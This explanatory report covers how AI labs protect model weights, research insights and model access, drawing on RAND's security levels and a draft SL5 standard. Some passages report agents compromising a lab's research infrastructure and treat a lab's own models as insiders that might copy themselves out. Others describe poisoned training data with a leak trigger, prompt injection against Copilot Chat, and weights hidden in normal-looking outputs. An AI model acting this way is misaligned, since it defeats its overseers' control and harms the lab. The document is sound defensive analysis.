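# Keeping AI-Accelerated Research Inside a Lab: Security Requirements and Whether They Can Be Met

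## What must stay inside an AI lab, and who might take it

AI-accelerated research is AI research in which AI models do a substantial part of the work, making it faster than people could manage alone. It happens mainly inside the few companies, usually called labs, that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Models there write code, monitor training runs and analyse results, and the better models this produces then help with the next round. A lab may want to keep the results to itself, for commercial reasons or because it thinks they would be dangerous in other hands. Whether it can do so depends on what it has to protect and who is trying to take it.

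### How far the acceleration has gone

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Most of the work runs through coding agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps, writing and running code. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time in OpenAI's research organisation was below total human working time. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This ratio only compares hours, and an hour of agent time may not be worth as much as an hour of a researcher's time.

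A better guide is how often the agents finish the tasks people give them. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates this, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the estimates. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

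The 46% covers tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that no longer needs people. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over since March, so some of the rise may not come from better models. In September the company wrote that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

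Even so, use of coding agents is growing very fast. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Emberson fitted the trend for Epoch AI, a research group, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Part of the growth may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

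METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models.

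Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind that estimate because Anthropic used its right to redact it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential material that could speed up other developers' work, so at least one lab already considers facts about its own research useful to rivals.

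### Weights, insights and access

A lab has three different things to protect, and they get out in different ways.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file that runs to terabytes for a leading model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, called them the crown jewels of an AI company because producing them takes computing power, data and all the lab's improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief with the file therefore avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides hardware, the thief needs the architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, but it may be possible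 to infer this from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the report on weights, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others apply after training or make a finished model cheaper to run. Their combined effect is large. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year.

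An insight can be tens of thousands of lines of code or a trick that a researcher explains in two sentences, and its size is not a reliable guide to its value. Experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A thief also needs only one version of a training recipe, which often exists as code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories.

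Access is the use of the lab's strongest models as a service, in which the user sends requests and gets work back while the file stays on the lab's machines. A lab can sell access widely, grant it to a few partners or keep it for its own staff, and it can set different rules for different staff. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical abilities in cyberattack, OpenAI required its own researchers to run the model in higher-security environments. A survey about hypothetical trades, included in OpenAI's November figures, gives a rough indication of what access is worth to people who have it. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the frontier coding agents. Answers about hypothetical trades deserve some caution, but these suggest that researchers value access highly.

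A hypothetical example shows how the three losses differ. A lab has an unreleased model that can do a research intern's work, and it trained that model with a new recipe that halves the computing power such a model needs.

A rival that steals the weights can use the model immediately. It can run as many copies as its chips allow and retrain them for its own purposes without oversight, and the lab can't shut them down. But the theft gives the rival only one model, which will become outdated. The weights may reveal some of the methods used to make it, but probably not all of them.

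If a researcher tells the rival the recipe instead, the rival doesn't benefit immediately, because it still has to find the chips, data and engineers to train its own model. The saving then applies to that model and every later one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. A small group without chips would gain much less, unless it sold the recipe to someone who had them.

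A rival that gets only an account, perhaps under a false name, can have the model write its code and work on its problems for as long as the account lasts. The lab can limit the traffic, look for suspicious patterns and close the account, but it cannot take back the outputs. The rival may use those to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

Automated research narrows the difference between losing a model's weights and losing research insights. A language model stolen a few years ago could answer questions and draft text. A stolen model that does research also gives the thief a research workforce, limited by the chips available to run it, that can look for the insights the thief failed to steal. This makes a theft of weights worse than the older comparison suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

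### Five grades of attacker

How much security a lab needs to protect any of this depends on who is trying to take it. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 sequel kept the same scale. Each grade describes an operation roughly as capable as one with a specified number of people, length of time and budget.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
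|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist, or an expert trying targets at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Individual professional hacker | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access to the lab |
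| OC3 | Insider | Far fewer resources and less expertise | Far less | Legitimate access to sensitive material |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group, routine operation | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | State resources, including legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

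Of the top two grades, a lab should expect to face OC4 more often than OC5. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that such a state cares about most. A lab that wants to withstand OC5 is therefore guessing how much some government wants its work.

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. A lab that has prepared for outside hackers only up to OC2 has therefore not prepared for its own staff. OC3 covers only insiders who act alone, but an intelligence service that bribes or blackmails an employee, or gets its own candidate hired, combines the insider's access with the resources of OC4 or OC5. RAND lists all of these methods and notes that real operations usually use several together.

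The scale grades operations by comparison, so an operation belongs to OC3 if it is about as capable as ten professionals working for months, whoever or whatever does the work. This matters more now than it did in 2024, because if agents can do a growing part of a hacker's job, fewer people and less money should be enough to reach a given grade. Agents inside a lab may also threaten its security. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that hosts its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

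RAND set five levels of protection to match its five grades of attacker. The levels are called WSL1 to WSL5 for weights (often just SL1 to SL5) and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights. Each aims to stop the attacker with the same number, so a lab at WSL3 should keep its weights from a criminal syndicate or a lone insider. RAND is less confident about the higher levels. It says a system at level 1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that one could plausibly claim a system at level 5 would stop most top-priority state operations. The requirements at each level differ between weights and insights, and each insight level includes the weight level of the same number. A lab can still aim higher for one than for the other, for example at WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

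Discussions of lab security commonly use these levels. RAND based the weight levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, and the insight levels on a workshop and follow-up with 20. The levels are informed judgements about which defences should stop which attackers, not findings from a record of attacks on labs that had reached each level. The 2024 report excluded the misuse of legitimate access to a model from its scope, so there is no comparable set of levels for access.

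### What differential use requires

Labs usually keep secrets to serve some further aim. For example, a lab might want time to use a strong model for defence before attackers have a similar one. OpenAI mentions alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, and securing critical infrastructure as possible uses of automated research. Differential use means that a lab and those it chooses to share with benefit from its research, while the lab keeps it from everyone else for as long as the intended purpose requires.

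The time available is the lab's lead, or how long outsiders take to match what it has internally. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and rivals match it in September, the lead was eight months, although it looks like three from outside.

Differential use then needs five things to hold together:

1. The weights stay with the lab and those it admits.
2. The insights stay inside too, or reach others late enough that they cannot build on them in time.
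3. The lab limits access to its strongest models, so that outsiders cannot get the same benefit by renting them or by training on their outputs.
4. The lead lasts longer than the purpose requires.
5. The lab spends the lead on that purpose.

The fourth condition lends itself to simple arithmetic. Count in months from the day the lab has the model. Let *w* be the month in which a rival gets the weights running, *i* the month in which the insights leak, *b* the time the rival then needs to build a model with them, *a* the month in which the rival gains enough access to do without a model of its own, and *d* the month in which it would have got there independently. The lead is whichever comes first:

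lead = min(*w*, *i* + *b*, *a*, *d*)

Suppose a lab wants to use its lead to find and repair flaws in widely used software, which takes nine months. The weights never leak and access stays closed, but a researcher takes the recipe to a rival in month two, and the rival needs six months to train a model with it. The lead ends in month eight, one month too early. Even without a leak, independent discovery would have limited the lead, and security can do little to change *d*.

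The fifth condition is unrelated to theft. A lab could keep everything secure for nine months but spend that time training an even stronger model, without making the software any safer.

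## Protecting model weights

Of the three things a lab has to protect, the weights are the easiest to guard because they form one very large file that hardly anyone needs to read. A researcher can pass on a training recipe in a phone call, but several terabytes of weights have to leave over a network or on a storage device, and the transfer may take long enough for someone to notice. In 2024, RAND gave this as one reason for concentrating on weights. Many people in a lab need to know a model's architecture, and its description is small, but most people who work with the weights only need to run the model, which a lab can allow without letting them copy the file.

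A lab can't simply lock its model weights away. Customers expect the model to be online all the time, so the machines that hold the weights have to send data out constantly. Serving many customers also requires many copies of the weights, and some research requires direct access to them.

### What each level adds

RAND based its security levels on 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, which it sorted into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy on a weaker server. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks or leaked signals, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against real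 systems.

RAND's experts then estimated the chance that a single operation of each grade would succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company, on a scale from 1 (at most 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Bribery scores 1 for the two lowest grades, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for a state's top-priority operation. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for the three lowest grades, 3 for OC4, and 5 for a state's top-priority operation. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably feasible only for the two state grades.

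RAND based the levels largely on these scores. It put each defence at the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use the attack that the defence counters, then adjusted the placements with the experts. Each level also includes the defences from all lower levels.

| Level | Where the lab keeps the weights | How people reach them | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Mostly in commercial cloud data centres, with basic encryption | Relevant groups of staff have access, and the lab logs it | No set number |
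| WSL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops; the lab blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them | Relevant staff use hardware security keys | No set number |
| WSL3 | In a few central locations, on dedicated machines | Staff go through hardened interfaces; sensitive code changes need two people | Two |
| WSL4 | In physically separate setups with hardware limits on output | All traffic passes through simple, special-purpose hardware | Four |
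| WSL5 | In completely isolated networks, or in tamper-proof modules that cannot output the weights | Nobody works alone, and armed guards protect the site | Eight |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. The number of layers rises because a state may have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and each could defeat a layer without warning.

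WSL2 consists mostly of good industry practice, and the biggest changes come at WSL3 and WSL4. WSL3 must also guard against insiders, so it restricts even people with authorized access. At WSL4, the lab stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and RAND expects a security team of about 100 people with the power to overrule product managers. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a lab with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

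RAND designed the levels for five settings: training, research on trained models, the lab's internal use, public service to customers, and installation at another organisation's site. Research is the hardest to secure. Popular software for debugging models and for interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) gives its user the full weights, which WSL3 allows only inside an isolated network. At WSL5, RAND expects training and the most hands-on research to move into completely isolated networks. Models used by customers or the lab's own staff would run in sealed modules that can answer requests and accept limited retraining but cannot release the weights. RAND knew of no such module in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues for developing hardware-enforced protection of weights, partly for national security settings that need more protection than current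 chips provide.

### How the main defences work

A lab usually starts by reducing the number of copies of the weights, because it can't protect copies it has lost track of. At WSL3, researchers cannot copy the weights just for convenience. A new data centre may need a copy, but several people, including a senior executive, must approve making one, and RAND would let only 20 people make copies. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

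Requiring a second person's approval means that one stolen account or one bribed employee is not enough to gain access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for someone else to authorise the request. The permission expires automatically. RAND applies a similar rule to the code that guards the weights. At WSL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, so that an attacker with several stolen accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Two employees working together can still get around these controls, which is one reason the higher levels also require closer vetting.

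Hardened interfaces let people use the weights without being able to read them. RAND offers three versions:

- The lab permits only a few functions that its security team has reviewed, such as taking in text and returning the model's answer. Reviewers have to consider repeated use, because a function that reveals very little each time may reveal everything after enough calls.
- Researchers can run any code they like on the machine that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can come out.
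- Researchers work freely in a room with no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

The first version suits customers and routine retraining. The other two give researchers more freedom, though the isolated room is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

None of this protects weights from someone who controls the server on which the model is running. Encryption keeps a stored file safe, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing deals with this by doing the work inside a sealed-off part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment:

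1. The chip generates an encryption key inside the protected area and never releases it.
2. The weights arrive encrypted, and only that key can open them.
3. The chip checks that the code it is about to run carries a valid signature, which the lab gives only to code it has audited.
4. That code decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and lets out only the response.

If confidential computing works as intended, an intruder with full control of the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for production and the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attack. Progress since then has been partial. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reported that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell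 chips still depended on the server's main processor, and that chip makers still left physical attacks out of their threat models. Current chips also could not stop an intruder from combining individually harmless operations to get data out.

### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting how fast data can leave is the defence that makes most use of the size of the weights. An intruder who has defeated every other defence still has to move a large file, and a low enough limit gives the lab time to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems where its weights reside. The company considered this measure fairly specific to protecting weights, whereas most of its other measures follow established practice.

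If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, an intruder who already has full access to them would need about 23 days to copy them out at 1 megabyte per second.

That is too optimistic, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each number is rounded to take up less space, and part of a model may be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the full size. For a 2-terabyte file that means 200 gigabytes, which would take a little over two days to steal. The table applies several of RAND's suggested limits to both sizes.

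| Rate at which data leaves | Whole file (2 TB) | Effective size (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| One researcher's quota of 1 gigabyte a month (WSL3) | 167 years | 17 years |
| Fifty researchers' quotas combined (WSL3) | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| 5% of the file's size per year (WSL4) | 20 years | 2 years |

The quotas work well against a lone insider but much less well against a group or an attacker who has taken over many accounts, so RAND would also limit how many people have a quota.

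Weights are harder to protect when the model serves the public. Suppose the same model has a billion users, and each receives 10 kilobytes of text a day, or a few pages. The service then sends out 10 terabytes a day, five times the size of the weights. A cap on total output must allow at least that much, so it protects very little. A thief who could divert 1% of the traffic would have the whole file in 20 days, and a security team that watched only the total might see nothing unusual.

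The limits therefore have to apply to each channel separately. If each account is capped at 10 kilobytes a day, one account would need more than 500,000 years to receive the file. An attacker who controlled a million accounts would need 200 days, so the lab also has to look for accounts that act together. Connections that do not serve customers, such as those to the lab's offices, can have far lower limits.

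This arithmetic also shows how demanding WSL4 is. RAND's suggested limit of 5% a year applies to all of a protected setup's connections combined, which for this file allows 100 gigabytes. The public service sends out that much in about 14 minutes. RAND allows a setup to be as small as one machine, but to stay within the limit, the lab would have to divide the service among about 36,500 separately capped setups. RAND offered the 5% as an example and called for more research on the right figure. Its experts disagreed heatedly about such limits, with some thinking them extremely useful and cheap to adopt and others thinking them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The example suggests that both could be right about different settings, since a limit that would barely affect a research cluster could shut down a public service.

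Even with a well-chosen limit, an intruder who controls the server can hide data in the model's ordinary-looking answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed checking for this by running the same requests again on a trusted machine and comparing the answers. However, uncompromised machines also produce slightly different results because of rounding in their calculations, and a patient intruder can hide data in those differences.

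*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tries to solve this by adding up weak evidence over many responses while keeping false alarms rare. In tests on four openly available models, the method caught a cruder form of the attack every time, usually within 14 responses, but missed some slower and more careful attacks even after 250. The paper concludes that such checks could make bulk theft very slow but would not stop small secrets from leaking. They would therefore help protect weights, but not an encryption key or a few lines describing a training method. Limits on data also do not stop distillation.

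Anthropic expected the limits in its 2025 controls to become low enough over time that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult. It thought it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. It did not require the controls to withstand state attackers who specifically target the company. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers on checking responses, so the company's staff were still working on the problem in October 2026. The most detailed newer proposal for limits comes from an industry group.

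### The SL5 Standard

RAND described its top security level without explaining how to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to work that out with security staff from the labs, government specialists and data centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its first draft standard, version 0.1, which is dated March 2026 and was published in May. Besides weights, the standard is meant to protect research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model.

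Thiergart and colleagues intend their design mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. They argue that by then a model's economic value will come increasingly from research inside the lab and less from serving customers, which matters because the design does not allow public access. The lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no external connections. This network contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated areas that hold the weights, each within a single building. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave on confined machines, to keep untested code away from the weights.

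Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and the lab sets the limit low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. This assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues state, that the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. Automated research could produce too much output for that assumption to hold. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have agents that write 10 million tokens a day, or roughly 40 megabytes of text. Together the agents would produce 40 gigabytes a day and use up RAND's 5% allowance for a 2-terabyte model in two and a half days. The draft suggests keeping more of the work inside the enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out. Each of these reduces the data that leaves but gives researchers less to look at.

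The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance or fills in blanks. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation lets each organisation choose which actions need two people. The overlay focuses this control on operations involving the most sensitive models and their encryption keys, and requires at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Organisations with high security needs already use the catalogue, so they can see what the overlay adds. Version 0.1 is partial and covers measures that take years to prepare. The full version will build on an existing US Defense Department baseline.

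The target is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Most of the preparation has to come much earlier:

- **Facilities.** The draft draws on US intelligence rules for rooms that hold highly classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with shielding against electronic signals and double-door entrances that admit only authorised people. Builders need to include the shielding from the start.
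- **Chips.** The chips must protect their own memory from the server around them, encrypt data passing between chips and resist tampering. Designers have to include these features before a chip goes into manufacture, so a lab that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation.
- **Staff.** Thiergart and colleagues define five levels of vetting. Only people at the highest may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two must always be present. A lab needs time to find, screen and train enough of them, and private background checks may not be good enough without government help.

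In *Security*, a talk from the year before the draft, Thiergart (2025) explained why labs can't simply copy government practice. US security clearances take too long for the industry, many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and strict compartmentalisation would slow research too much. She also listed as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running models at all. According to the draft, it can for internal work.

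Several other large questions remain open. Labs increasingly train models across several sites, but under the draft any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make such training impractical. The network also has to take in outside data, which may contain material designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current methods can't reliably detect such material when a sophisticated attacker has prepared it. They also treat a lab's own models as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, but the first draft has no measures specifically to prevent this. A lab would also certify its own buildings, and the authors do not know how much assurance that provides.

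Timing may be a more immediate problem. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 falls at the early end of the period in which SL5 is supposed to become possible. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's description of its project, says that on the default path the labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. If so, the models that most need this protection would lack it for their first months or years.

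### Security against a determined state

A common objection is that no system can keep out a determined state. Some of RAND's experts agreed, claiming that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Others thought WSL3 would be enough against any attacker. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that WSL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

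Under RAND's definitions, a system at a given level should stop most attacks of the matching grade, but not necessarily all of them. Such a defence can still be well worth having, but the chance of a loss grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40%. A lab that several states target repeatedly therefore needs the chance per attempt to be very low.

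Independent layers of defense are supposed to achieve this. If an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer, two layers let through 25% of attacks, four let through about 6%, and eight let through 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. A bribed administrator or a compromised supplier may defeat several at once, so the true success rate is probably much higher, and nobody has the data to say how much. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

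A better argument for these defences is that they delay theft, since differential use requires secrecy only for a limited time. Under the WSL4 limit in the example, a state that had broken in completely and stayed hidden would still need two years to get a usable version of the model out over the network. That is long enough if the lab needs a nine-month lead. The state would have to use another method, such as taking the hardware or recruiting people who can authorise a copy, which would cost more and carry a greater risk of discovery. Thiergart makes a similarly modest claim, that labs can make attacks much more expensive.

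The argument is weaker when the attacker is the lab's own government. RAND assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, and warned that security is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. Locks and staff vetting offer little protection against a government that can legally enter the lab's buildings and compel its staff to cooperate.

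## Protecting algorithmic insights

Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. A training method that takes 40,000 lines of code fills about 2 megabytes. At about 1 megabyte per second, copying the 2-terabyte model would take 23 days, but copying the code would take two seconds. The code would use 0.2% of the monthly quota that RAND suggests for a researcher at WSL3.

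Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's framework for protecting algorithmic insights on 20 July 2026. Compared with defences for model weights, its defences depend far more on what each person knows, where they work and whom they talk to.

### What makes an insight hard to hold

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide insights by the stage at which they apply:

- Training insights change what a model learns from or how it learns. Besides new architectures and better ways to clean data, they include scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computing power or data.
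- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one, and so are methods that retrain only a small part of the model.
- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better work out of it. They include ways to round the model's numbers and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.

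The definition covers both an idea and the code that implements it, but excludes weights, raw data and methods that are already public. RAND's scheme for categorizing the workshop notes also includes knowledge of what does not work, which can save a rival months of failed experiments.

The kind of insight affects who would want it. A group without many chips gains little from a better way to train a leading model, but post-training and inference insights take little compute to apply, so a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download. A lab worried about misuse by small groups may therefore have more reason to guard these insights than the training methods that need the most compute.

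Six properties describe how hard an insight is to protect and how much a thief would want it.

| Property | What it describes | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much code or explanation the insight takes | People can memorise or pass on a short one |
| Access | How many people need it for their work | Every extra person is another possible leak |
| Medium | Whether it exists in code, documents, slides or memory | Each form is open to different attacks |
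| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from a model's behaviour or published results | Internal secrecy can't hide what a product makes obvious |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models, hardware and tasks | A widely useful insight attracts more thieves |
| Shelf life | How long until someone else finds it or something better replaces it | Protection is worth paying for only until then |

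Some algorithmic insights are much easier for outsiders to detect than others. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was easy to notice, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

Insights such as the attention mechanism can be hard to guard for some of the same reasons they are valuable. An idea that improves many kinds of model can't depend much on the details of any one of them, so it may be short enough to explain in conversation. A lab also gets the most from such an idea by letting many teams use it, which means more people could leak it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*.

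### How RAND consulted its experts

Ten of RAND's 20 experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in writing. Before the workshop, participants completed worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for comments.

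Experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each attack was feasible and whether a defence could reduce the risk. RAND combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. It then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' scores and adjusted the levels that proved too weak or too strong.

A score made this way mainly shows how many experts thought an attack feasible. If all 20 believe that an amateur could sometimes trick an employee into giving up a password, the attack gets the top score even if it usually fails. The 2024 scores are easier to interpret because they were estimates of the chance of success. According to another chapter of the 2026 report, the experts rated attacks directly from 1 to 5, so it is unclear which method was used. That chapter also refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix does not contain them, so outsiders can't check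 how close any of the judgements were.

The panel also knew more about security than about AI research. RAND lists eight specialists in security engineering or leadership, three in human intelligence (spying through people), and one in AI research. The group was well placed to judge how a spy would approach a researcher, but perhaps less able to judge which ideas a research team can keep from its colleagues. The panel gave its views 14 months before publication, and AI agents took on much more of the labs' work in that time.

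### Forty-four ways to obtain an insight

RAND identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. It carried over 38 from the report on weights and added six, mostly because people can see, hear and repeat an insight:

- Former employees take knowledge with them, sometimes without realising that it is secret.
- In elicitation, a spy steers an apparently innocent conversation towards the information they want.
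- External surveillance means watching or listening from outside the building, for example with a telescope or a drone.
- Internal surveillance relies on a hidden camera or microphone in a place where people discuss their work.
- Shoulder surfing is looking at someone's screen or papers in person.
- An attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place when it meets a certain trigger.

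Some of these attacks need very little skill. In a 2016 experiment that RAND cites, testers posing as attackers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half the time in under 15 minutes. A glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal a short insight, whereas it would at best help someone stealing weights with a later step.

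The experts judged several attacks feasible even for OC1, the amateur with $1,000. These included using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, slipping malicious code into open-source software and learning from former employees. These attacks work mainly because the defender makes mistakes. Tampering with hardware before delivery is much harder, since it takes physical access or contacts in manufacturing.

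Labs sometimes leak material by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic leaked about 500,000 lines of source code, in roughly 1,900 files, from its coding tool Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Days earlier, *Fortune* had reported that the company had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. Much of Claude Code is the kind of scaffolding that RAND counts as an inference insight. The code was too long for anyone to memorise, but its length did not protect it from accidental release.

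The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, including bribery, planted job candidates, and staff who say too much at a conference or a dinner. Such disclosures are more likely because AI researchers are used to discussing their methods and may not know which details their employer considers secret. A lab can't block these conversations the way it can block a suspicious file transfer. The experts broadly agreed on the ranking, but it's hard to say how much weight it deserves because RAND had no count of how labs have actually lost insights.

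### Leaks through a lab's own AI tools

AI tools inside a lab can also reveal restricted material to people who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose a coding assistant can read the lab's entire codebase, while each researcher can open only part of it. A researcher on an unrelated project asks for help with a slow training run, and the assistant suggests code from a restricted method. The researcher has learned the method without breaking a rule. The same can happen if the lab trained the assistant on restricted code, even if the assistant can no longer read that code.

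An attacker can do this on purpose with an ordinary employee's account. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the assistant will read. RAND cites CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. It let attackers use prompt injection to extract source code and passwords from other people's private projects.

Automated research increases this risk because agents are more useful when they know about the lab's other work. Agents also leave logs, notes and drafts, any of which may contain the insight. The experts discussed leaks through AI tools in May 2025, well before agents at OpenAI were running for three times as many hours as people worked.

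From ISL2, a lab must review any use of sensitive insights as training data, and at ISL4, staff working on them may not use coding assistants that send data to outside companies. Neither rule prevents an assistant that the lab runs itself from moving material between teams. The stricter access rules at ISL3 could prevent this if each assistant had only its user's permissions, but it would also lose the broader access that makes it useful. If a model has learned a restricted method in training, changing its permissions doesn't help, and the lab would probably need separate models for separate teams.

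### Compartmentalisation

RAND's main method for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which divides information, people and systems so that people can access only what their work requires. This limits what an attacker gains from one break-in and reduces the number of people who know everything about a method. RAND leaves each lab to decide where to draw the boundaries. A lab might separate new architectures from data processing, current abilities from future research plans, or general improvements from those that mainly enable dangerous abilities.

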